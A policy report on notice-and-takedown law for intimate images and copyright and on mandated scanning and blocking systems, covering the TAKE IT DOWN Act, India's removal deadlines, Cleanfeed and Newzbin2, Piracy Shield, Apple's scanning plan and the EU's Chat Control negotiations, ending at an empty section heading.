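In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. Universal Music had YouTube remove it. Lenz sent a counter-notice, got the video back after about six weeks and sued under section 512(f). In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit agreed with her that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it also held that the sender needs only an honest belief that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable, so a careless sender who gave fair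 use some thought is not liable. The parties settled in 2018, eleven years after Lenz posted the video.

Claims against senders of false copyright notices have succeeded where the sender obviously knew the notice was false. Diebold, which made voting machines, sent notices in 2003 to stop students from publishing internal emails about flaws in its equipment. A federal judge found that Diebold had known some of the emails were not protected by copyright, and the company paid $125,000. In 2013 the press officer of a group called Straight Pride UK answered a student journalist's questions, disliked the article and sent a notice claiming copyright in his own answers. The journalist's blog host, Automattic, sued him and won $25,084, of which more than $22,000 was for lawyers' fees. The press officer never appeared in court, so Automattic may not have collected anything.

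Copyright owners can reasonably defend the lenient standard for mistaken notices. Even appeal judges disagree about fair use, so a photographer without a lawyer may misjudge it, and a fine for every mistake would deter her from protecting her work. But the same standard protects companies that send millions of notices.

### How many notices are wrong

The main measurement comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They randomly sampled about 1,800 of the more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive of such notices, received over six months in 2013. Reviewers compared the work named in each request with the material it targeted and recorded any defects or signs of lawful use.

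In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material was not the work named in the complaint. Across the whole archive, that would be about 4.5 million requests. The reviewers also found clear reasons to question the validity of 28.4% of requests, such as a possible fair use or a description too vague to identify anything.

Many of the requests counted in the 28.4% may have been justified, so it is not a rate of false notices, though it is often quoted as one. The figures are also weak evidence about individuals with a grudge, because nearly all the requests were automated ones about Google search results, sent by or for large copyright owners. The researchers separately studied notices sent to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses were more common. About 70% of those notices raised serious questions. One prolific sender accounted for many of them, but the share was still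 more than a third without her.

More recent evidence comes mainly from companies that receive notices. YouTube's first copyright transparency report, published in 2021, estimated that abuse was more than thirty times as common through its public complaint form as through tools it reserves for vetted copyright owners. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to remove competing shops from search results. Platforms benefit when complainants look bad, and a lawsuit contains allegations rather than findings. Still, the YouTube comparison matters for intimate images, because a removal form for victims has to be open to everyone.

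### The victims' case for speed

Campaigners for fast removal can cite an experiment described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). Researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, then reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. The study covered one platform and a small number of images, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

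Hindi (2026), reporting on the study for the University of Michigan, concluded that legal pressure matters. But copyright is no substitute for a law on intimate images. A woman usually owns the copyright in a photograph she took of herself, but not in one her former partner took, and a deepfake may have no copyright owner. Women who have used copyright notices to protect their privacy were also, strictly speaking, repurposing the DMCA. It is hard to object to what they did, and it shows that the law protected copyrighted works much more strongly than people's privacy.

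### What the Take It Down Act requires

Congress responded in May 2025 by making it a crime to publish such images and requiring platforms to set up a removal procedure within a year. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (US Congress, 2025) lets the person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, file a request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and contact details. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the platform does not have to check who the sender is.

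The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The duty covers services that mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

A platform that removes material in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. But the immunity applies when the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts or circumstances, so it seems to depend on someone having looked at them. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) notes that the Act does not define a "valid" request, which could mean one with all the required parts or one that is also true. On the stricter reading, a platform has two days to decide whether a stranger consented to a photograph.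 Platforms face little legal risk from removing too much, since their terms of service and other federal law already make it difficult for users to sue over a deleted post.

The Act has no counter-notice process, no duty to restore lawful material and no penalty for knowingly false requests. According to EFF, it also doesn't protect a platform that refuses a request because it thinks the sender is acting in bad faith. A platform that wrongly refuses a request faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

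Omitting the counter-notice can be defended. A counter-notice copied from the DMCA would let an abuser have the image restored unless his victim filed a federal lawsuit within about two weeks, and it could tell him where she lives. Mistakenly removing a lawful nude picture also usually harms the public less than removing a lawful documentary. However, these mistakes mostly harm people with little political support. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that she worries about false requests against transgender people and against sex workers who post their own images.

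Another omission is harder to defend. To convict someone under the criminal part of the Act for publishing an image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the image is "not a matter of public concern", but Congress did not repeat that condition in the removal part. So people might be able to have a newspaper photograph removed even when its publication could not be prosecuted. In July 2025 the satirical cartoon *South Park* showed a deepfake of a naked President Trump wandering through a desert. A court would probably find the clip too absurd to pass for real, and so outside the definition of a forgery, but a moderator with two days and a queue of complaints might remove it to be safe.

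### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline, and the agency opened a site for complaints (FTC, 2026). It then sent warning letters to a dozen "nudify" sites that appeared to have no removal process, asking each company to get in touch within 48 hours about its plan to comply (FTC, 2026).

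These letters are the toughest step the agency has publicised under the removal rule, and no fine appears to have followed. The Justice Department has moved faster. In June it announced a criminal case over websites that allegedly published AI-made intimate images, and seized their domain names. NCOSE, a campaign group that supports the Act, is pleased with the start of enforcement in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

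Indicator checked 16 services three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report fake intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting methods were awkward, such as Bluesky's, which required a victim to have an account. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC tells platforms to consider how people without accounts can file. It also says platforms should give each request a tracking number and, if they refuse to remove an image, tell the victim why. It recommends no similar steps for people whose posts are removed.

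#### Selective enforcement

The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and the FTC can fine platforms over what they leave online, so it could favour the president's friends and frighten critics. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, President Trump said of the Take It Down bill, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", because nobody, he said, was treated worse online. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) reads the remark as a statement of intent. It may equally have been a joke, and the Act does not cover ordinary mockery, because a removal request must concern an intimate image.

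Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to face few consequences whatever they do, while less favoured ones hurry to look compliant. The outcry over Grok makes X the obvious test. So far the FTC has sent X the same reminder it sent other platforms, which neither confirms nor refutes her prediction.

The FTC's record elsewhere gives critics some support. According to Techdirt, the agency sued a transgender health nonprofit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. That case did not involve intimate images. But Congress extended the FTC's authority under the removal rule to nonprofits, which the agency normally cannot regulate, so it could also fine a community forum run by a charity.

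#### Is there any documented misuse?

The Act meets only part of the test for repurposing. It has a documented aim and a clause that would make misuse easy, but there is still no public record of a later use outside that aim. Critics have published many warnings but no well-documented false request. Six months is a short time, and the evidence would be hard to find in any case. Urban and her colleagues could study copyright notices because Google and others deposited them in a public archive, but nobody can deposit requests that point to intimate images in the same way. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* therefore asks companies to add the number of requests to their transparency reports. Victims' advocates want figures too. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, told Axios in *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) that lawsuits might give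 the FTC an occasion to explain how platforms should decide. Advocates quoted there fear that platforms will leave too many images up, so the same figures could settle their argument with the critics.

### The platform's calculation

Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that no lawyer would advise risking $53,000 to keep one post up (*Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*).

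Suppose that keeping a lawful post is worth $1 to the platform, which is generous for most posts. Suppose also that if the platform wrongly keeps an image, it has a 1% chance of paying the full penalty. The expected cost of that mistake is 1% of $53,088, or $530.88. Let *p* be the chance that a request is valid. Keeping the post then costs *p* × $530.88 on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × $1. Removal is cheaper when

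*p* × 530.88 > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1 / 531.88, or about 0.19%.

A platform that thought 99.8% of such requests were false would still do better to grant them all.

The result depends heavily on the guess about enforcement. The statute punishes a failure to "reasonably comply", so the FTC may forgive an honest error, and $53,088 is the maximum penalty. If the chance of a full penalty is one in 10,000, the threshold rises to about 16%. With no penalty, the platform has no financial reason to remove anything. Five minutes of review by a moderator paid $24 an hour costs $2, twice the value of the post in this example. A platform that considers only these costs will therefore avoid careful review and either grant or ignore nearly every request, depending on the expected penalty. The experiment on X fits that pattern. X granted every copyright complaint, which carried a legal threat, and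 none of the complaints under its own policy, which did not.

Real companies also care about their reputation, their users and sometimes the truth, so the calculation shows only which way the law pushes them. That pressure will be strongest on small sites without moderators.

#### Adding a counter-notice

A counter-notice hardly affects the platform's first decision on whether to remove a post. If one in ten wrongly removed posts is restored, a wrong removal costs the platform about 90 cents instead of $1. The threshold for removal falls slightly, to 0.17%, so the platform removes as much as before.

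The difference comes after the poster files a counter-notice. Under section 512, a service that then restores the material on schedule keeps its protection, so its expected penalty is zero and it will put back a post worth even a few cents to it. This helps lawful posters who know the procedure and are willing to identify themselves. The same rule, applied unchanged to intimate images, would also restore abusers' uploads, because the platform would have no more reason to examine a counter-notice than it had to examine the original request.

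#### Charging for false claims

A fee changes the incentives of the person who sends the request. Suppose senders must pay $500 if they are caught making a knowingly false request, and one in twenty is caught. The expected cost is $25, enough to discourage a prankster but trivial to a politician or a company with something to hide. The platform's threshold stays at 0.19%, and it still grants almost every request, but fewer of them are false.

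How much a fee for false requests helps depends on whom it deters. If 100 of 1,000 requests are false and the fee stops 80 of them, wrongful removals drop from 100 to 20. But if it also deters 5% of the 900 victims, 45 real images stay online. Charging for every request would be worse, since victims would pay most of the fees.

Congress could pay the fee to platforms that expose a false claim. If a platform could prove the falsity of one in ten of the false requests it refused, and received $500 each time, refusing a false request would be worth $51 on average instead of $1, and the threshold would rise to almost 9%. But platforms would then earn money by accusing complainants of lying, a poor incentive in a system for victims of sexual abuse. Paying the person whose post was removed avoids that, and gives the one party who knows the facts a reason to come forward.

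### India's three-hour deadline

India requires platforms to remove content much faster than the United States does. Amendments to its rules for online intermediaries, in force since February 20, 2026, require platforms to label synthetic audio and video that could pass for real. Platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or an official notice, down from 36. For complaints about nudity and sexual images, including altered ones, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its immunity for what users post.

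The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made or altered with AI. So the amendments, though supported as a response to deepfakes, also give officials a faster way to remove ordinary speech. Platforms have almost no time to question an order, particularly one that arrives at night, and they risk far less by wrongly removing content than by delaying.

Reports have linked the 2026 rules to the removal of satire, but the link is hard to establish. The rules do not exempt parody, so their text plainly puts it at risk. But Indian officials can also order online material blocked under an older law, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, and those orders are usually confidential. In February 2025, a year before the new deadlines, the authorities blocked the website of the Tamil magazine *Vikatan* after it published a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi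 in shackles beside Trump. The Madras High Court ordered access restored, on condition that the magazine took the cartoon down while the case continued. To attribute the removal of a satirical post to the 2026 rules, an observer would have to know which power officials used and whether the platform would have resisted if it had had 36 hours. Without that information, the case against the rules rests on their wording and on how officials had already used their older powers.

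### An appeal that suits intimate images

A bill can keep the 48-hour removal deadline and let the poster appeal afterwards. Victims still get fast removal, provided the image stays down during the appeal. The poster should have to claim that the person depicted consented, that someone else sent the request, or that the image is not intimate. The last two claims are quick to check, but consent takes longer. If the poster has to prove consent, as a defendant should in a civil suit, honest performers who kept no paperwork will sometimes lose their appeals.

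The platform should not give the poster the victim's name or contact details. Tech Policy Press stresses that victims must be confident of their privacy throughout the process, and an abuser could file an appeal just to obtain an address. Withholding these details makes it harder for a poster to sue over a false request, so a court should be able to order disclosure once the poster has produced some evidence that the request was false. The pending NO FAKES Act also has a counter-notice, but it concerns voices and likenesses, where the danger to the complainant is usually smaller.

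A platform that reviews a request, records its reasons and refuses should also not owe a penalty merely because the FTC later disagrees. If such a rule cut the chance of a full fine from 1% to 0.01%, the threshold in the calculation above would rise from 0.19% to 16%, a bigger change than either a counter-notice or a fee achieves. Under this rule, some images that should be removed will stay up because of bad but documented decisions, so victims need a quick way to ask a court to order removal.

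The penalty for false requests should require at least recklessness, so that it covers senders who did not care whether their claim was true. Requiring a knowing falsehood would repeat the weakness that *Lenz* exposed, while an ordinary negligence standard could penalize a distressed teenager who misidentified a picture. The removal rule should also include the criminal part's exception for matters of public concern, though platforms should apply it narrowly. Platforms should publish how many requests they receive and refuse, and how many decisions they reverse on appeal. These totals would reveal nothing about any victim, and Congress could use them to check whether the critics of 2025 were right.

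## Deciding whether to require scanning or blocking

A removal rule does nothing until somebody complains, and many victims never do because they are small children or do not know that the picture exists. Campaigners therefore ask legislators to make platforms search for illegal material, or to make internet providers block the sites that carry it. The Take It Down Act already moves slightly in this direction, since a large platform can hardly find "known identical copies" of an image without software that compares files. A duty to scan or block creates a permanent system that other people may later want to use.

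### How matching works

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known files. The simplest fingerprints change completely if someone alters a single pixel, so they find only exact copies. Services that look for child abuse images mostly use a more tolerant kind, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture, turns it grey, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting numbers stay almost the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, and the system reports a match if they are close enough to an entry on the list.

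The software compares numerical fingerprints of pictures, so it cannot tell whether a fingerprint came from a photograph of child abuse or a cartoon of a prime minister. A company that receives the list usually cannot check it either, because fingerprints do not reveal the pictures and the company may not lawfully hold the originals. Anyone who can add an entry can therefore make the system search for something else, without new code or equipment. Blocking systems work in the same way, with a list of web addresses in place of fingerprints.

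A list contains only images that someone has already found and checked. To find new ones, a service needs a classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse. Detecting grooming, in which adults approach children in order to abuse them, requires software that analyses conversations and has to distinguish an adult posing as a teenager from two teenagers flirting.

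AI makes classifiers more attractive to legislators, because every picture a generator produces is new when someone first posts it. A bill that requires platforms to "detect" sexual deepfakes in effect requires a classifier, whether or not its sponsors realise this. The classifier would also have to determine whether the person shown had consented, which is impossible to tell from the picture.

### How the errors add up

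Suppose a classifier scans 1 billion images, 1,000 of which are abusive. If it catches 99% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it finds 990 abusive images and produces about 1 million false alerts, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct.

In general, if *r* is the share of images that are abusive, *t* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent images that it wrongly flags, then

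share of alerts that are correct = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The classifier would do very well in a laboratory test with equal numbers of abusive and innocent pictures, but it does badly in this example because innocent pictures are so much more common. For half the alerts to be correct, *f* would have to be about a thousand times lower, at roughly one in a million.

Suppose a matching system's list already contains half the abusive images, and the system finds 99% of those and wrongly matches one innocent image in a billion.

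| | Classifier | Matching against a list |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images found | 990 | 495 |
| Abusive images missed | 10 | 505 |
| Innocent images flagged | 999,999 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.1% | 99.8% |

All these rates are assumptions, and a matching system that accepts looser resemblances will make more mistakes. Misses matter too. The best argument for classifiers, which the table does not refute, is that matching overlooks every new image, and a new image may show a child whom the police could still rescue.

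A provider can have people check the alerts. At 30 seconds each, a million alerts take about 8,300 hours, roughly what four people work in a year. But a service that carried a billion images a day would need more than a thousand reviewers working eight hours a day, nearly all of them looking at private pictures of people who had done nothing wrong. Review also misses some errors. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs a San Francisco father had taken to show a doctor his small son's infection. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police cleared him but Google did not restore his account.

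Scanning fewer people helps much more. If investigators scan only accounts they already have grounds to suspect, and one in a hundred images in those accounts is abusive, about 91% of the images the same classifier flags will be abusive.

### Cleanfeed and Newzbin2

BT, the UK's largest internet provider, built Cleanfeed in 2004 to stop its customers from reaching child abuse images, though no statute required it to. The list of sites came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. As security researcher Richard Clayton described it on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the network diverted all traffic to any internet address that hosted a listed site. A second machine then checked which page the customer had requested and blocked only the listed ones, so other pages at the same address stayed available.

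Newzbin was a members-only site that helped people find pirated films on Usenet, an old network of discussion forums. Six film studios won a copyright case against its operator in 2010. The site closed, but an almost identical one, Newzbin2, opened at the same web address, run by unknown people beyond the reach of the English courts. The studios then sued the internet provider BT to make it block the site. According to *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), a report from the Society for Computers and Law, the studios saw this as a test case and meant to seek similar orders against the other big providers.

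They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which implements a 2001 EU directive. It lets the High Court issue an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright. Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios on July 28, 2011. Prosser (2011), in *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site*, sets out how he answered BT's objections:

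- BT argued that nobody was using its service to infringe. The judge replied that its customers were downloading the films through it.
- BT said it did not know of any particular infringement. He held that knowing about infringement on a large scale was enough.
- EU law shields a "mere conduit" from liability and forbids general duties to monitor. He found that the law still allows a court to order a conduit to end an infringement, and that blocking one site is not general monitoring.
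- BT invoked freedom of expression, which only restrictions "prescribed by law" may limit. He thought the order foreseeable from the statute and the directive, and proportionate.

BT's own filter, Cleanfeed, also counted against it. A digest of the judgment, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, records that the company had "proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny having it. A provider that had never built a filter could at least have argued that blocking was difficult.

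SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) prints the final order of October 26. BT had 14 days to block Newzbin2 and could comply by using Cleanfeed. The order also covered any other address whose "sole or predominant purpose" was to provide access to the site. The studios would tell BT in writing which addresses to block, without going back to the judge each time. BT needed the studios' written consent to suspend Cleanfeed temporarily without risking a breach.

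BT also had to pay for the blocking. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judge regarded this as a cost of running a business that profits from the service infringers use. He accepted that customers could get round the block, but thought the order justified even if it stopped only a minority.

BT did not appeal, and the studios' success prepared the way for more orders. In 2012 the court ordered providers serving some 94% of UK fixed-line users to block The Pirate Bay, according to vLex's *Dramatico Entertainment Ltd and Others v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd and Others*. In 2014, three years after the BT order, the owner of Cartier and Montblanc asked for blocks on sites selling counterfeit goods. Section 97A covers only copyright, but Arnold granted the orders on the basis of the court's general powers and another EU directive. SCL's *New Kid on the Blocking Order* (2014) called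 this a novel remedy, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2016, as SCL's *Blocking Injunctions and Trade Marks* (2016) reports.

#### Was this repurposing?

The best reply is that a judge approved each step in public. Parliament had given the courts power over service providers in copyright cases, the studios had to prove their claim, and BT could object. BT said the ruling was helpful because it showed that rights holders must convince a judge, according to the BBC's *BT ordered to block links to Newzbin 2 website*. The Cartier orders also included a sunset clause, according to 11 South Square's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*.

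This answers the charge of secrecy, but BT still had to use Cleanfeed for a purpose other than the one it was built for. The case fits this report's definition loosely, because no statute had required the system, which also meant that no statute limited its use. The court might have ordered blocking even without Cleanfeed, since Section 97A would still have existed and the court later made orders against providers with other blocking systems. The filter probably made the first order easier to win, and perhaps cheaper to obey.

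Using Cleanfeed, BT's filter for child abuse images, to block pirated films also put its original purpose at risk. Many more people now had a reason to defeat the filter, and Newzbin2 threatened to break it. A BT spokesman said the company would be appalled by any attempt to sabotage technology that protected people from such material. The Internet Service Providers' Association thought Cleanfeed unsuited to heavy traffic, and compared the new use to sending motorway traffic down a small rural road in Scotland.

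In August 2011, within days of the judgment against BT, the government dropped a separate plan for blocking pirate sites under the Digital Economy Act 2010. The telecoms regulator had reviewed the plan first. The studios therefore got their block under a power older than the one Parliament had debated most recently.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy built a blocking system for piracy from the outset. A 2023 law led to Piracy Shield, a platform that the communications regulator, AGCOM, has run since February 2024. Accredited rights holders enter the addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. The deadline is short because a football match loses most of its value when it ends. But no judge reviews an address before it is blocked, and neither the provider nor the site's owner has time to object.

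In October 2024 the system blocked an address that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people all over Italy lost access to their files for several hours. Earlier that year it had blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which serves many unrelated websites from shared addresses.

Its scope has grown nonetheless. A tax and economic decree that Parliament converted into law in October 2024 extended the duty to providers of virtual private networks and of the lookup services that translate web names into numerical addresses. The decree also loosened the test, so that an address no longer had to serve only illegal purposes to be blocked. In 2025 AGCOM extended the rapid procedure from live sport to film premieres and other live programmes.

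All these uses concern piracy, so Piracy Shield is an example of function creep within a single aim, not of repurposing. The 2023 statute also mentioned premieres from the start. The defence that a legislature openly chose each extension is weaker because one of the largest came in a package mostly about other things.

### The terrorist-content database

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. European governments had been pressing them to act, but no statute required it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which the companies founded in 2017, now runs the database. At first the database concentrated on groups on a United Nations sanctions list. That left out the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack, so the forum expanded the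 database to cover footage of such attacks. In 2021 it announced that it would also cover attackers' manifestos and some other publications.

Each addition is easy to defend, and each member decides for itself whether to remove what it finds. But outsiders cannot inspect the entries, and matching suits terrorist content less well than child abuse images, which are illegal wherever they appear. The same execution video can be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence of a war crime on a third, and its fingerprint is identical in all three places. Sexual images of adults have the same problem, because a picture that is unlawful on a former partner's page may be lawful on the performer's own.

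### Apple's plan to scan on the device

Cleanfeed and the terrorist-content database work on a company's own equipment, so they can't check content that end-to-end encryption makes readable only to the sender and recipient. Client-side scanning avoids this limit by checking content on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption.

In August 2021 Apple announced a limited version, in which an iPhone would compare photographs with a list of fingerprints before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple would accept only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, so no single government could add one. Apple would not be able to examine any picture until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then check the pictures and report real cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house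 for such reports. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year.

Critics objected mainly that the system could be expanded to search for other material. Apple promised to refuse any government that asked for this, but its promise could not bind a court or a legislature. The company postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. It later made part of the critics' argument itself, telling a campaign group that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

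*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen specialists in cryptography and security, gives the fullest version of the objection. Police normally need a reason to search a particular person, but a scanner on every phone searches everyone without one. The paper calls this bulk interception, spread across people's own devices. Extending it from abuse images to terrorism or dissent would take a policy decision and a new list of material to detect, and users could not tell that the list had changed. The paper adds that offenders can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, and that the software gives hackers one more thing to attack.

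Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials in British signals intelligence, replied in 2022 that such systems could be safe if several independent child-protection groups controlled the list. The IWF's claim is more limited. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the charity wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and protects privacy. The IWF is right that matching reveals little about people whose pictures do not match, and the error arithmetic also supports its position. But accuracy does not protect anyone if the list changes, because a system that made no mistakes would find dissidents' leaflets just as reliably.

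The decision depends mainly on whether institutions can hold a list to its original purpose for decades. Apple's two-jurisdiction requirement was a serious attempt to ensure this. It would have stopped a single government from quietly adding entries, but a legislature could still have ordered Apple to drop the requirement.

### The EU's permanent regulation

The European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse in May 2022, and opponents soon called it Chat Control. It would have let authorities issue detection orders requiring services, even encrypted ones, to scan users' messages for known and new abuse images and for grooming. The European Parliament took the position in November 2023 that a judge should issue these orders and that they should cover only individuals or groups reasonably suspected of a link with abuse material.

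The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took two years longer to agree. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, put mandatory orders back into the text in July, as Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material* reported. It dropped them that autumn after opposition from Germany and others, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. A diplomatic source in Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content* complained that the new draft removed most of the added value of the Commission's proposal.

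Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports from leaked documents that governments want to let services scan everyone voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. An interim law that lapsed in April 2026 and returned in July allows voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently do this, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

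| | Material | Whose private messages | Who approves the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Known images, new images, grooming | Anyone on a service under an order | A court or an independent authority |
| Parliament, late 2026 | Known images | Specific users | A judge |
| Governments, late 2026 | Divided, with at least nine for all three | Anyone on a service that chooses to scan | The provider itself |

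In May 2026 Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, tried to combine the two approaches. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise texts on detection* (2026) would let providers voluntarily search private content, using indicators from a new EU Centre, for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting child abuse. Providers would have to tell the Centre in advance and publish their error rates, and national authorities could suspend the searches.

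A national authority could also seek a detection order against specific users. The authority would need clear indications, from lawfully obtained information, that they had a link to abuse material or grooming and had used the service for it in the past 12 months. The provider and the EU Centre would comment on a draft order before a judge or an independent administrative authority decided. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming.

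Negotiators have provisionally settled much of the rest. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), a June note from the Council of the EU, lists a fundamental rights officer for the EU Centre and a rule against keeping or forwarding manifestly unfounded reports. Europol, the EU police agency, had once asked for unfiltered scanning data, but it would get personal data only through justified requests, case by case.

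#### Encryption, and the talks of December 2026

Under the provisional text, the regulation cannot weaken or circumvent encryption, or oblige any provider to decrypt messages. The two Council notes describe the effect differently. The May note treats encrypted content as outside the regulation, so nobody could search it under these rules. The June note treats encrypted communications as inside the regulation, but without a duty to decrypt them. On the June reading, a provider that chooses to scan messages on its customers' phones might not be breaking the rules.

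The difference became important when a new draft from Ireland, which now chairs the Council, leaked on December 1. The German Bar Association warned that the draft removed the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the association thinks this could permit client-side scanning.

*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats. In October the Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, cited a Council note in which the chair said it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed any order that led to indiscriminate scanning.

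A German diplomatic cable of November 18 shows that EU governments still disagreed widely. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* cites the cable as reporting that France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Spain's representative pointed out that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If those videos were public, they are weak evidence for scanning private messages, because existing rules, according to the Council's own note, do not stop providers from searching public content.

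Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The same article reports that the Irish chair was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups.

Both sides increased the pressure before the December 8 meeting, which is meant to conclude the talks. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* by Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament and a leading opponent of the regulation. O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF had told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement. On December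 2, Reuter thought it far from certain that the meeting would produce an agreement.

### Drafting the duty

A bill that requires matching should specify the material it covers and the body that keeps the list, and forbid adding any other material. That body should be independent of the police and of companies that would profit from a longer list. Auditors need access to the original images because they can't check the list from fingerprints alone. Apple's rule that two organisations in different countries must supply each entry is worth copying, although it delays action on new images. The bill could let one organisation add an entry for a few days while another checks it.

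For sexual images of adults, victims can supply the list. StopNCII, a British service, lets people make a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own phone, so the picture never leaves it. This also means nobody has checked the entry, so a platform should look at the matching picture before removing it.

The "sole purpose" wording in the EU text limits what providers may do under that regulation. It would not clearly have protected BT, because the studios relied on a different statute. A drafter who wants to prevent another Newzbin2 has to add a ban on any court or authority ordering the system's use for another purpose under any other law. With that ban, film studios would have to pay for their own blocking system or do without, which seems fair. A later legislature could still repeal the ban, but only by a vote.

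Court approval works best for decisions about particular people or sites. A judge cannot sensibly review a million file fingerprints, but can decide whether there is evidence against an account or whether a site exists mainly to break the law. The Newzbin2 order let the studios add addresses to the block themselves. A bill can allow such additions on terms set in advance, requiring the applicant to report them to the court, pay for wrongful blocks and return for renewal. For live events or an image that is spreading fast, the block can start at once and a judge can confirm it within a day or two. Anyone whose lawful site is blocked needs a way to get it restored within hours.

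Targeting is harder, because both sides have a good argument. The arithmetic is a strong reason to limit classifiers and grooming detection to accounts already under suspicion. But that suspicion can come from providers' own searches, and reports from these searches are among the Council's examples of "clear indications". If the Parliament ended the searches altogether, there would be no grounds for some targeted orders. A defensible compromise is to allow matching against known images for all unencrypted content and to require a judge's order for any detection that relies on a prediction. Legislators who choose it should acknowledge that it would still miss a new image from an abuser whom nobody suspects.

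The EU's clause can be read in two ways, so a rule on encryption should state whether it covers scanning on the device, and whether it binds companies that scan voluntarily as well as authorities that might order them to. If encrypted messages are protected, some abusers will use them without being detected. Reports from recipients then become more important, and the bill should make them easy to send. Phones can also help without reporting anybody. Apple kept Communication Safety, which warns children before they view or send nude pictures. In *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, Tsai (2025) wondered whether this feature would satisfy the EU, and a reader replied that it protects children from nudity but does not catch adults who share abuse images.

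## Limiting the reuse of age checks, reports and other collected data

Laws against AI harms can create records that are useful for other purposes. A chatbot company that has to protect children may hold copies of adults' passports, and a duty to report threats puts private conversations into police files. The usual safeguard is purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. Governments in Singapore and England found that such a rule can fail even when officials mean to follow it, and Europol asked for data without any such rule.

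### Singapore's contact-tracing data

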